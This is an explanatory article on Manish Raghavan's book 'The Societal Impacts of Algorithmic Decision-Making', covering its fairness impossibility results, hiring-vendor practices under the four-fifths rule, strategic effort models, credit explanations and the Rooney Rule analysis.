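# Manish Raghavan's "The Societal Impacts of Algorithmic Decision-Making"

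## The book, its argument and its reception

*The Societal Impacts of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) is a book by Manish Raghavan, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It is about what happens when organizations use algorithms to make, or help make, decisions about hiring, lending and bail. Raghavan wrote it as his doctoral dissertation at Cornell University, completed in 2021. It collects eight studies that he and his co-authors first released between 2016 and 2021. In most of them, the authors prove theorems about simplified models of scoring, hiring or learning. The last two are closer to legal and policy research. One concerns the claims that sellers of hiring software make on their websites, and the other concerns the reasons that American lenders must give to people they turn down.

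Jon Kleinberg, a professor of computer science and information science at Cornell, supervised the dissertation and co-wrote six of its eight studies. Raghavan spent a summer as an undergraduate doing research with Kleinberg and then chose Cornell for his PhD, according to *Algorithms and AI for a better world*, a profile by his current department, MIT EECS. The earliest of the studies came out in 2016, the year he received his undergraduate degree.

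The dissertation became a book because it won the 2021 Doctoral Dissertation Award from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing researchers and professionals. Harvard CRCS's *CRCS Postdoc Manish Raghavan awarded 2021 ACM Doctoral Dissertation Award* (2022) reported the award on June 2, 2022, when Raghavan was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard. Since January 2014, ACM has published every winning dissertation in its own series, ACM Books, according to the University of Waterloo's guidance on the award. The first three volumes listed in dblp's *ACM Books*, a bibliography of the series, are also dissertations. Raghavan's book, number 53, was published in September 2023 and has 364 pages. ACM describes the series as research monographs and graduate-level texts, and readers of this book need to be able to follow a proof.

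### Risk scores and base rates

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a computed rule, usually a statistical model fitted to past cases, to make a decision about a person or to give a human decision-maker a number to consider. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, the paper behind chapter 1, point out that judges and doctors typically receive an algorithm's estimate as one input to a larger decision. Their examples are a tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will be arrested again, an advertising platform that estimates whether a user wants a product, and a medical test.

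In each case the number is a risk score, an estimate of the probability that a person has some property. The people who actually have the property form the "positive class," whether or not the property is desirable. For a bail tool, the positive class could be the defendants who will be arrested again within a set period, and for a lender it could be the applicants who will repay.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the property. Suppose a lender records only whether each applicant missed a payment in the past year. Among applicants with a clean record, 90% repay, and among the others, 60% do, so the lender gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.6. Suppose there are also two groups of applicants. In the first, two thirds have clean records, so the base rate is 2/3 × 0.9 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.8. In the second, only one third do, and the same calculation gives 0.7. If the lender approves everyone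 who scores above 0.8, two thirds of the first group get loans and one third of the second. The lender ignores which group an applicant belongs to and treats people with the same record alike. The book begins with the question of whether this result is fair, and by what measure.

This lender has an unrealistic advantage, since it knows the two repayment rates exactly. Kleinberg and his co-authors deliberately give their decision-maker the same advantage because they want to find limits on what any score can achieve. A limit that holds when the rates are known perfectly applies all the more when an algorithm has to estimate them from incomplete data.

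### The eight studies

The research chapters fall into three parts. Part I, "Theoretical Foundations for Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making," opens with the 2016 paper, which Raghavan wrote with Kleinberg and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan. They prove that three reasonable tests of a fair risk score conflict unless the groups have equal base rates or the algorithm predicts perfectly. In chapter 2 Raghavan returns to that conflict with Geoff Pleiss, Felix Wu, Kleinberg and Kilian Weinberger. In *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017), they loosen the tests until a realistic score can sometimes pass them, and find that the best way to do so is to withhold information about randomly chosen people. They call their findings "unsettling."

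Chapter 3 comes from Raghavan's work at Microsoft Research with Aleksandrs Slivkins, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Zhiwei Steven Wu. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (2018), the four study online services that learn from their users as they go, such as an app for driving directions. They construct a case in which a minority of users gets worse service because a majority uses the same system, although one would expect the majority's data to help.

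Part II, "Models of Behavior," consists of three papers that Raghavan wrote with Kleinberg alone. Chapter 4, from *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2018), is about a hiring committee that undervalues candidates from one group, and about the Rooney Rule, which requires American football teams to interview at least one minority candidate for head coach. Chapter 5, from *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019), is about the difference between effort that improves a person and effort that improves only the person's score. The book changes "Invest Effort" in that title to "Behave." In chapter 6, from *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), they prove that when two firms both adopt the same, more accurate ranking of applicants, the overall quality of their hires can fall.

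Part III is titled "Application Domains." Chapter 7, written with Solon Barocas, Kleinberg and Karen Levy, draws on *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2019), by Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, which examined the websites of 18 vendors of hiring assessments and compared the vendors' claims with US discrimination law. Chapter 8, written with Barocas and Andrew Selbst, is about explanations of credit decisions. US law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal, such as insufficient income. Computer scientists have proposed a more exact explanation that states the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as earning $5,000 more. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan argue that both kinds of explanation rest on assumptions that often fail, including that a change in a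 recorded feature corresponds to something a person can do.

A ninth chapter, "Future Directions," closes the main text, and the e-book edition lists a set of appendices after it.

### One argument or eight papers

A generous reader can take all this as a single account of algorithms as participants in social systems. The wording isn't Raghavan's, but the order of the parts suits it. The lender in the example above has no competitors, its applicants never change their habits, and no law applies to it. Part I is about how such a lender's scores affect different groups. Part II adds people who respond to a score and a second firm that uses the same one. Part III adds statutes, regulators and the companies that sell the software. Each addition has a consequence that nobody could have worked out from the score's accuracy.

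The chapters are also connected. In the vendor study, Raghavan and his coauthors used formal definitions of fairness, the subject of Part I, to ask what companies mean when they call a hiring test "unbiased." In both Chapters 5 and 8, a score depends on recorded features, which people can change only through actions that may have several effects at once. A borrower who moves to a better-paid job raises her income but also resets her length of employment, so she may still be denied the loan. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming, effort that raises a score without improving the underlying quality, as a special case of this mismatch between features and actions.

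Elsewhere the fit is poor. Chapter 4 has no algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan model a human committee that picks a few finalists and divides each minority candidate's true potential by a factor greater than one before ranking the candidates. They work out when the Rooney Rule raises the expected quality of the finalists and when it lowers it. This depends on the size of the bias, the number of minority candidates relative to the rest, the number of finalists, and how common outstanding candidates are. Chapter 3 does have an algorithm, but it doesn't accept or reject anyone. Raghavan and colleagues explicitly distinguish their problem from the allocation of scarce goods such as bank loans, because their system can serve every user to the best of its ability.

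The models do not build on one another, which is a more serious difficulty for the generous reading. Pleiss and colleagues assume that the two groups have different base rates. In chapter 4, potential has the same distribution in both groups, an assumption Kleinberg and Raghavan defend as the first case any analysis of bias has to get right. Under that assumption the base rates are equal, and the conflict in chapter 1 disappears. The applicants in chapter 6 belong to no groups and do nothing to improve their ranking. None of the eight papers combines groups, strategic applicants and competing firms in one model, so none contains a theorem about the social system as a whole.

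Raghavan has claimed less unity for the work than a generous reader would. When ACM (2022) asked how he had organized the dissertation, he answered that it takes ideas from computer science, economics and legal scholarship and is "loosely organized according to those topics," without a clean separation between them. The three parts roughly follow that order. He said his aim was to "rigorously work through the consequences of deploying algorithms," especially predictive ones. The chapters can all address that question using different models.

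Raghavan compares algorithms with the people who would otherwise make the decisions. In a talk at New York University with the same title as the book, Raghavan (2021) promised to explore how technical tools can clarify goals such as fairness, inform questions of law and policy, and counteract human bias. A chapter about a biased committee therefore fits his plan even without an algorithm in it, because an employer that does not buy the software relies on such a committee. Raghavan told ACM that he was somewhat optimistic about computational tools because decades of research have documented bias in human decisions, and algorithms may help people understand and control it. He added the condition that those who deploy algorithms must understand the setting in which they do so. The publisher is similarly guarded, offering "actionable insights" but no easy solutions.

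If anything beyond the common question unites the collection, it is probably a pattern of argument. In several chapters the authors take something that looks plainly beneficial or costly, add one neglected fact about real settings, and find the opposite of what one would expect. More data can harm a minority of users, and restricting a committee's choice can improve its shortlist. The monoculture result follows the same pattern. Chapter 5 is an exception because its main result is constructive. Whenever any reasonable scoring rule can induce the effort an evaluator wants, a simple weighted sum of the features can too.

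### Awards and reviews

The ACM award, which comes with $20,000, was one of three honors for the dissertation. Raghavan's *Other Writing* page also lists the dissertation award of Cornell's computer science department and an honorable mention from SIGecom, ACM's special interest group on economics and computation. SIGecom gave its 2021 prize to Ellen Vitercik of Carnegie Mellon University.

SIGecom's *Doctoral Dissertation Award* gives the reasons for the honorable mention. The citation bears on the question of unity because it describes the thesis as "a set of highly visible and influential papers." It begins with the fairness trade-offs and says that they, along with a closely related discovery made independently by others, "substantially shaped the research directions" of algorithmic fairness. It also praises the qualitative work on hiring and consumer finance (chapters 7 and 8) but does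 not mention anything from Part II. That is a little surprising from a society for economics and computation, since the chapters on effort and on competing employers use economic theory most directly.

The book itself seems to have received almost no comment. Searches for an independent review turn up booksellers' listings, talk announcements and award notices, but no review. This is probably because a reviewer would have had little new to report. By September 2023 the fairness paper had been public for seven years and the most recent of the eight papers for about two, so researchers who wanted to use or dispute a result could already cite the paper. Even ACM's interviewer asked only one question about the dissertation as a whole before moving on to the 2019 study of hiring vendors.

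Most of the response has therefore been to the separate papers, and it continues. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a study of how far learning algorithms can overcome errors that many systems share, credits the 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalizing algorithmic monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan himself list the 2021 paper among the warnings about monoculture and conclude that the practice is less problematic than its critics supposed.

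## Fairness measures and how hiring vendors use them

The earliest of the eight papers grew out of a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that gives American courts a score for the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that the tool was biased against African-American defendants. It overestimated risk more often for black defendants and underestimated it more often for white defendants. Critics of the report replied that COMPAS was equally well calibrated for both races, meaning that black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate.

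Both findings can be true, because they concern different measures. Kleinberg and colleagues turned the measures into three conditions on a risk score:

- Calibration within groups: in each group, a fraction z of the people scored z have the property. If this fails, a judge has a reason to read the same score differently for black and white defendants.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the property get the same average score in each group.
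- Balance for the negative class: people who lack the property get the same average score in each group. If this fails, defendants who will not be rearrested get higher scores in one group than in the other, although they have done nothing to warrant it.

ProPublica's complaint was about the two balance conditions, and its critics' answer was about calibration.

### Why the conditions conflict

Kleinberg and his co-authors proved that the three conditions conflict unless the score predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. Their proof needs little more than counting. In a group of N people with base rate p, pN are positives (people with the property). Calibration means that the group's scores must also add up to pN. Among the people scored 0.8, for instance, 80% are positives, so their scores add up to the number of positives among them. The same holds at every other score.

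Now let x be the average score of the positives and y the average score of the negatives. The total is also pNx + (1 − p)Ny. Setting the two totals equal and dividing by N gives

px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = (1 − x)p/(1 − p).

For each base rate this is a straight line. The balance conditions require both groups to have the same x and the same y, so their shared point must lie on both lines. Lines for different base rates meet only at x = 1, y = 0, where every positive scores 1 and every negative scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two lines coincide and the groups can share a point. For example, giving everybody the base rate as a score satisfies all three conditions, but it doesn't distinguish between people. Even with equal base rates, a score that is more accurate for one group violates the balance conditions because it puts the groups at different points on the same line.

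Here is an example with two groups of 100 people and calibrated scores of 0.8 and 0.2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People scored 0.8 | 50, of whom 40 are positives | 20, of whom 16 are positives |
| People scored 0.2 | 50, of whom 10 are positives | 80, of whom 16 are positives |
| Base rate | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Average score of positives | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Average score of negatives | 0.32 | 0.24 |

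The first average is (40 × 0.8 + 10 × 0.2)/50 = 0.68, and the others are calculated the same way. If the scores are risks of rearrest, people who will not be rearrested get higher scores on average in group 1 than in group 2, and people who will be rearrested get lower scores on average in group 2 than in group 1. These are ProPublica's two complaints about COMPAS, and here they arise from scores that are perfectly calibrated and do not use group membership.

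Settling for approximate fairness does not help much. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that if all three conditions hold to within a small error, either the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The smaller the error, the closer one of these must be to holding exactly. They note that Chouldechova, and separately Corbett-Davies and colleagues, reached similar impossibility results for yes-or-no predictions at about the same time.

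### Giving up one condition

One option is to drop calibration. Hardt and colleagues, also in 2016, showed how to equalize both kinds of error for yes-or-no predictions if nothing else is required. However, the same prediction then means different things for different groups.

In Chapter 2, Pleiss and colleagues make the opposite choice. They keep calibration and require only one kind of balance, such as equal average scores for negatives or an equal weighted sum of the two kinds of error. This is possible in principle because each group's line contains one point with the required value. But if the scores for the worse-served group can't be improved, the only way to equalize is to make the other group's scores less accurate. Pleiss and colleagues do this by replacing the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated but their errors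 increase, and no other calibrated method has lower error.

In the example, a court that wanted to address ProPublica's main complaint would have to raise the average score of group 2's negatives from 0.24 to 0.32. Giving half of group 2 the base rate of 0.32 as their score raises that average only to about 0.28. To reach 0.32, the court has to give everyone in the group that score, which discards all the information it had about them. The gap between the two groups' average scores for positives then doubles, from 0.18 to 0.36. If the scores for group 1 were any less accurate, even this would not be enough.

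Pleiss and colleagues ran into that last problem with real data. When they tried to equalize the average COMPAS scores of black and white defendants who did not reoffend, no calibrated solution existed. On a data set of incomes, they could equalize one type of error between women and men, but this widened the gap in the other type. The adjustment did little harm only in a test on heart disease, where the two age groups had similar levels of error to begin with. They advise practitioners to choose between calibration and equal error rates, and to look for more data or better features for the group whose scores are less accurate.

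### What the theorem leaves open

Kleinberg and colleagues do not intend their theorem to condemn COMPAS, or to excuse it on the grounds that nobody could have done better. They say that they are not analyzing particular tools or recommending how to settle the conflict, and that their result applies equally to scores assigned by people.

When base rates differ, some imbalance is unavoidable, but its size depends on accuracy. If the base rates in the example stay at 0.50 and 0.32 but better data allow calibrated scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the gap between the groups' average scores falls from 0.18 to 0.10 for positives and from about 0.08 to 0.05 for negatives. So anyone who defends a tool by citing the theorem also has to show that the tool could not be more accurate.

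Calibration is also weaker evidence of fairness than it sounds. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (2018) shows that, under very general conditions, an algorithm with low prediction error often ends up calibrated without anyone aiming for it, so a vendor who reports calibration may be reporting little more than a good fit to the data. The data may also be flawed. Kleinberg and colleagues take the record of who is a positive as given, and for a bail tool that record consists of arrests. If the police arrest members of one group more often for the same conduct, a score can be perfectly calibrated to the arrests and still exaggerate that group's risk of offending.

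The theorem is about scores, but a judge who receives a score still has to make a decision. According to *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), a suitably designed calibrated score can lead a rational decision-maker to make decisions with equal error rates in both groups. These decisions will generally be less accurate than the best ones available.

### What hiring vendors promised

All three conditions assume that someone eventually learns who had the property. Employers often can't, because they never find out how rejected applicants would have performed. Even for the people they hire, "good employee" may mean high sales, a good review or a long stay. The vendors that Raghavan and colleagues studied had to decide what "fair" means despite these problems.

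The researchers began with 322 companies: the 300 best-funded recruiting start-ups on Crunchbase, a business database, and 22 more from two industry reports. They dropped companies that had no English-language website, did not assess applicants at the screening stage, or did not clearly use prediction, which left 18. In April 2019 they followed every internal link on these companies' websites, read the white papers and watched the webinars. Eleven vendors offered questionnaires, six analyzed video interviews and six used games. Some offered more than one type of assessment.

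Fifteen of the 18 vendors mentioned bias, at least in general terms. Only seven discussed legal compliance or adverse impact (a markedly lower selection rate for one group) in relation to their own product, and three, HireVue, pymetrics and PredictiveHire, named the four-fifths rule. Some other claims were hard to understand, such as Knockri's description of its AI as "unbiased because of its full spectrum database." Most vendors did not make clear on their websites whether they had validated their assessments, that is, checked that the assessments measure something relevant to the job.

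The researchers had no access to the models or to applicants' results, and they did not request sales demonstrations, so they could not tell whether any of the products worked or whether a vendor was doing more or less than it advertised. The study does show which idea of fairness the vendors considered worth advertising. Every vendor that made a concrete claim referred to equal outcomes, meaning similar selection rates across groups, and none promised calibration or balance.

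### The four-fifths rule as a target

The reason is probably legal. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating applicants differently because of race, sex or another protected trait. Disparate impact is using a procedure that puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, whatever the employer intended. A disparate impact case has three steps:

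1. The plaintiff shows that the procedure produces a substantial difference in selection rates.
2. The employer can defend the procedure as a business necessity, usually with evidence that it is valid.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another procedure would have served the employer about as well with less disparity.

The four-fifths rule applies at the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978. Those agencies will generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). Suppose the scores in the table were estimates of job performance and an employer interviewed everyone above 0.5. It would interview 50% of group 1 and 20% of group 2. The ratio is 0.4, so the assessment fails the rule even though its scores are calibrated.

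Several vendors avoided this result by testing their models in advance. They compared the selection rates a model would produce for different groups, changed the model or its data if a group's rate was too low, and tested again. HireVue and pymetrics removed or gave less weight to features closely correlated with a protected trait. They reported that this often reduced adverse impact with little loss of accuracy, which is plausible when a model has many features.

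Ranking applicants within each group and taking the same top percentage of each would be more accurate, but US law prohibits it. The US Employment Service once reported scores on its General Aptitude Test Battery as percentiles within ethnic groups. The Justice Department challenged the practice in 1986 as disparate treatment, and Congress banned it in 1991. To stay within the law, the vendors use data on race and sex when building a model but not when scoring an applicant. As of 2019, as far as Raghavan and colleagues knew, nobody had challenged this approach in court.

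Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer has to validate a procedure only if it has a disparate impact. An assessment that passes the rule at step one therefore never reaches step two, and whether to check that it works becomes a business decision. The third step also pushes vendors to reduce disparities. If software can easily find a less disparate model, an employer that doesn't look for one may be liable for a disparity it could have avoided.

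### Raghavan's testimony to the EEOC

On January 31, 2023, Raghavan took these concerns to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII. His written testimony focused on the shift from applying the four-fifths rule after hiring to applying it in advance. An auditor reviewing past hiring has data on the actual applicants, but a developer has to guess who will apply and can choose a guess that favors the model. If a model selects too few people from some group, the developer can add well-qualified members of that group to the test data, which raises the measured selection rate without changing the model. Having a regulator supply common data would not solve the problem, because models need different inputs, such as recorded interviews or answers to their own questionnaires.

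Differences in selection rates across groups also depend on the cutoff. Raghavan described an employer that tests a model with a cutoff of 0.5 and finds similar selection rates. More people apply than expected, so the employer raises the cutoff to 0.75, where the rates may be far apart. He suggested testing a range of cutoffs.

His most basic objection was that a model can satisfy the rule without predicting anything, since choosing applicants at random will generally satisfy it. A model can also select equal shares of two groups while its predictions are much less accurate for one of them, a difference psychologists call differential validity. The model then rejects qualified people in that group, and a regulator who sees only the selection rates cannot detect this.

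Raghavan did not ask the commission to abandon the rule. Its advantage over validity tests, calibration and balance is that it does not depend on past judgments of who was good. If an employer's old hiring decisions were discriminatory, a model that copies them will look accurate, but its selection rates will still reveal the discrimination. The rule also gives firms a reason to search among equally accurate models for one with smaller disparities. This assessment seems right, because the rule is useful as a warning and most of the problems come from treating a pass as proof of fairness.

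### The law since the hearing

At the same hearing, the law professor Pauline Kim pointed out in *Testimony of Pauline Kim* that the 1978 guidelines rest on the industrial psychology of their time and do not address some of the problems that predictive algorithms raise. A model may rely on a variable that strongly predicts the outcome its designer chose, such as time on the job, but has no clear connection to job performance. She urged the EEOC to make clear that a statistical correlation alone is not a defense. She and Raghavan later stressed in a law review article, *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024), that the four-fifths rule is not a legal test of discrimination, and that it flags some harmless practices while missing some that deserve scrutiny. Watkins and Chen (2024) trace how the rule nevertheless spread well beyond employment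 law and became a standard metric in software toolkits for measuring fairness.

Courts mostly prefer tests of statistical significance to the four-fifths rule, according to *AI Bias Panel Shows EEOC Should Ditch Four-Fifths Rule* (Webber, 2023), an article by a lawyer whose firm represents plaintiffs. For example, if 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,500 of 10,000 women pass an assessment, the ratio is 0.9 and the vendor can advertise compliance with the rule. But chance would almost never produce such a gap, so a court might well find a disparate impact and ask for evidence of validity. The exemption from validation that Raghavan and colleagues described is therefore less secure than a vendor's customers might think. The EEOC gave a similar warning in *Select Issues*, its guidance of May 18, 2023. A law firm's summary, *EEOC Guidance Tackles AI and Other Advanced Technologies in Employment Decision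 Making*, describes the agency as retreating to the position that the rule is only a "rule of thumb" and that complying with it might not be enough.

Since then the federal government has turned against the doctrine behind the rule. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional, as Knappenberger (2026) reported in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*. The office believes employers should be liable only for practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. Under its approach, aptitude tests and other selection procedures would count as job-related unless they were irrational or arbitrary. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines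 on unintentional discrimination in hiring.

If courts accept the Justice Department's view, vendors will have less legal reason to equalize selection rates, and employers will have less reason to validate a test that fails the four-fifths rule. The worry in 2019 was that employers could skip validation if a test passed the rule, and under the new reading many could also skip it if the test failed. But the opinion does not bind the courts, and Congress wrote the business necessity defense into the statute in 1991. Workers can still sue, and Kim told the commission that they, rather than the EEOC, bring the vast majority of employment discrimination suits. She added that rejected applicants often do not know that an employer used an automated system.

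## How people's behavior and data change what an algorithm does

A vendor that tests a hiring assessment on past applicants assumes that future applicants will behave like them. They may not, because people who learn what an assessment rewards will prepare for it, sometimes in ways that raise their scores without making them better at the job. In chapter 5, Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when an evaluator can design a scoring rule that leads people to prepare in ways that do make them better.

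Earlier computer scientists mostly treated any strategic response to a scoring rule as undesirable. Kleinberg and Raghavan object that people have no reason to improve if they can't influence their scores. Keeping the rule secret is not a good solution either, because information about it leaks out as people observe decisions, and insiders gain an advantage over everyone else.

### The effort model

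A person has a fixed budget of effort, such as ten hours, and divides it among several actions. Each action raises one or more features, such as a test mark. If x_j is the effort spent on action j, and α_ji is the rate at which that action contributes to feature i, the value of the feature is

F_i = f_i(Σ_j α_ji x_j),

where f_i is an increasing function that may flatten out as effort grows. The evaluator sees the features but not the actions, and combines the features into a score. The person then chooses the division of effort that gives the highest score. The evaluator may use any monotone rule, meaning roughly that better features never lower the score and that some improvement always raises it.

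An evaluator may want a person to spend their whole time budget on one action. Whether a monotone rule can induce this depends on whether the person could replace an hour of that action with less than an hour of other actions and do at least as well on every feature. If they could, no monotone rule will work, because the person could make the swap and use the time left over to raise their score.

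The converse is harder to prove. If no such swap exists, some linear rule (a weighted sum of the features) induces the action. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove this by showing that finding the swap that takes the least effort and finding suitable weights are dual forms of one optimization problem. So if any monotone rule induces the action, a linear one does too. The budget and the shape of the functions f_i affect which weights work, but not whether any do.

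### Studying and cheating

The main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. A student can study, cheat on the test, or copy homework answers from the internet. Suppose an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test mark, an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark, and an hour of studying adds 2 to both. Studying is the slower way to raise either mark alone. But matching the gains from one hour of studying would take 40 minutes of cheating and 40 minutes of copying, or 80 minutes in all. Because studying is the faster way to raise both marks, the teacher can get the student to study.

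The teacher still has to choose the right weights. If returns do not diminish, an hour of each action adds the following to the final grade:

| Weight of the test | Studying | Cheating | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 2 | 2.4 | 0.6 |

Studying is this student's best option when the test's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3. A teacher who distrusted homework and graded on the test alone would lead the student to cheat.

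If an hour of studying added only 1 point to each mark, the student could gain the same points from 20 minutes of cheating and 20 minutes of copying. No weights would then get the student to study, and neither would a more elaborate monotone rule, such as a bonus for doing well on both. The teacher would have to change how many points an hour of effort earns, for example by supervising the test more closely.

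The example suggests that evaluators should look for features that honest effort raises together. Kleinberg and Raghavan apply the idea to a review site that ranks restaurants by their ratings and number of visitors. A restaurant can raise one measure by paying for good reviews or the other by paying people to check in, but better food raises both.

An evaluator may be unable to encourage two good actions at once, even if it could encourage either alone. Suppose an hour of reading adds 3 to an essay mark, an hour of exercises adds 3 to a test mark, and an hour of copying from a classmate adds 2 to both. The teacher can encourage reading by counting only the essay, or exercises by counting only the test. But the teacher can't encourage both together, because half an hour of each adds 1.5 to both marks, and the student can get the same result from 45 minutes of copying. When there are many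 actions, finding the largest set that an evaluator can encourage together is computationally hard.

### Relaxing the assumptions

The model assumes that people optimize perfectly and that the evaluator knows how much each kind of effort improves each feature. It also assumes that these rates are the same for everyone, and the result about linear rules depends on this. Suppose one student gains 5 points an hour from cheating on the test and 2 from copying homework, while another gains 2 from cheating and 5 from copying. If an hour of studying adds 2 points to both marks, the first student studies only if the test's weight is below 40%, and the second only if it is above 60%. No weighting gets both to study, but counting only the lower of the two marks would. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) reports that later researchers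 proved more generally that nonlinear rules can succeed where linear ones fail when people differ in this way.

Repeated evaluation makes the evaluator's task easier, because real improvement lasts while people have to repeat gaming each time. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) studies people who move up or down through a series of levels. The long-run effort of improving is the one-time effort multiplied by 1 − βγ, where β and γ are numbers below 1 that reflect how much people care about the future and how much of an improvement they keep. If improving once takes 1.5 times as much effort as gaming and βγ is 0.5, improving takes 0.75 times as much effort as gaming in the long run, so the evaluator can encourage it.

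Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification*, let features affect one another. In one of their examples, about heart disease risk, both a better diet and medication lower cholesterol. Both reduce the risk, so neither is gaming, but a doctor may prefer the diet. If each unit of effort on a feature is as hard as the last, a patient can do best by putting all their effort into the feature that improves the score most for how hard it is to change. If each further unit is harder than the last, the patient spreads effort over every feature that helps. The classroom result, in which the student studies and never cheats, therefore depends on the tenth hour of an activity being no harder than the first.

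The student in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model also knows the grading scheme. Efthymiou and colleagues find that people who are unsure how a classifier works, or how one feature affects another, favor features that they expect to matter and are fairly certain about. Those may not be the features the evaluator wants them to change. If people are uncertain enough, no amount of effort gives them a good chance of passing.

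### Advice to rejected borrowers

US lenders must give rejected loan applicants reasons for the decision, but in practice they give no more than four, which leaves most of the scoring rule hidden. In chapter 8, Barocas and colleagues find several problems with these reasons and with explanations that describe the smallest change that would have led to approval, besides the mismatch between features and actions.

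To identify the smallest change, a lender has to compare changes in different units. Software usually converts them to a common scale based on how widely each feature varies in the lender's data. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either $6,000 more income or one more year in her job. If one lender's scale treats a year as equivalent to $5,000, the extra income counts as 1.2 years, so the lender tells her to stay in her job. If another lender's scale treats a year as equivalent to $10,000, the extra income counts as 0.6 years, so that lender tells her to earn more. Neither lender has considered which change would be easier for her.

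The advice can also go out of date, since lenders retrain their models. Even if the model stays the same, going further in the recommended direction may not always help. For example, the model might rate people with two to four years in a job above those with five or more, so a borrower who waits too long is worse off.

A lender could give better advice if it knew about an applicant's health, family and plans, but collecting that information would invade her privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an "autonomy paradox," because explanations are supposed to give people more control over their lives. Letting applicants test many changes for themselves would avoid the intrusion, but could reveal enough for someone to reconstruct the model, which lenders want to protect. A lender also has to choose which interest rate its explanation will help an applicant get, and it could choose the one most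 profitable for itself.

The authors recommend that lenders disclose how they generate explanations, and suggest exploring a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like the duty lawyers owe their clients. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how often explanations mislead borrowers. They call for research on what people do after receiving an explanation.

### When a required finalist improves the shortlist

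In chapter 4, the Rooney Rule changes a biased committee's shortlist only if all the finalists would otherwise come from the majority. The committee then replaces its lowest-ranked finalist with the highest-ranked minority candidate. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask which of these two candidates is better on average, given that the committee preferred the majority candidate.

They assume that potential follows a power law, as lifetime citations and record sales roughly do. The probability that a candidate's potential exceeds t is t^−(1+δ), and a small δ means that a few people stand far above the rest. Let α be the number of minority candidates divided by the number of majority candidates. In the simplest case there are two finalists, and the committee is so biased that it ranks every majority candidate above every minority candidate. For a large pool, and relative to the best majority candidate,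 the expected potential of the second-best is δ/(1 + δ) and that of the best minority candidate is α^(1/(1+δ)). The rule therefore raises expected quality when

α > (δ/(1 + δ))^(1+δ).

Minority candidates have to be more than a quarter as numerous as majority candidates if δ is 1, but only about 7% as numerous if δ is 0.1. When talent is this unequal, the second-best person in a large group is usually far below the best, so the best person in a much smaller group can easily be better than the second-best.

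When the bias is milder, the committee's decision carries some information, because an outstanding minority candidate might have made the shortlist despite the bias. By Kleinberg and Raghavan's formula, if δ is 1 and the groups are equally large, the rule raises the expected quality of a two-person shortlist only when the committee undervalues minority candidates by a factor of about 1.9 or more. If there are half as many minority as majority candidates, the threshold is about 2.9. Below these thresholds, the rule lowers expected quality. If the rule is beneficial with a given number of finalists, it is also beneficial with one more.

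To use these results, an employer would need to know how biased its committee is. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate this from past hires. If half the applicants but only one in five of those hired came from the minority group, and δ is 1, the estimated bias factor is 2. But the calculation attributes the whole shortfall to bias because the model assumes that talent has the same distribution in both groups. The model also assumes, unrealistically, that the committee's judgments contain no random error.

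The model also treats bias as fixed. *The Effect of the Rooney Rule on Implicit Bias in the Long Term* (2020) considers repeated selections, because a panel may become less biased as it sees how good minority candidates are. It notes that in 2020 the National Football League began requiring two minority candidates on the shortlist for head coach. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) extends the model to candidates who belong to several affected groups at once.

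### When other people's data helps or harms

People can also change what an algorithm does without meaning to, because their data affects how it treats others. In chapter 3, Raghavan and colleagues imagine an app that directs drivers over one of two bridges without knowing which is faster. The majority, 95% of drivers, can use only the top bridge. Of the minority, 95% can use only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either.

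The app uses a standard algorithm that adds a bonus to options with little data. This encourages exploration, which means trying an option to learn about it even if another currently looks better. When the majority uses the app, it has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it tends to send minority drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. Without the majority, it has more data on the bottom bridge and tends to send them over the top one. The majority's presence therefore makes these drivers worse off if the top bridge is faster and better off if the bottom bridge is faster.

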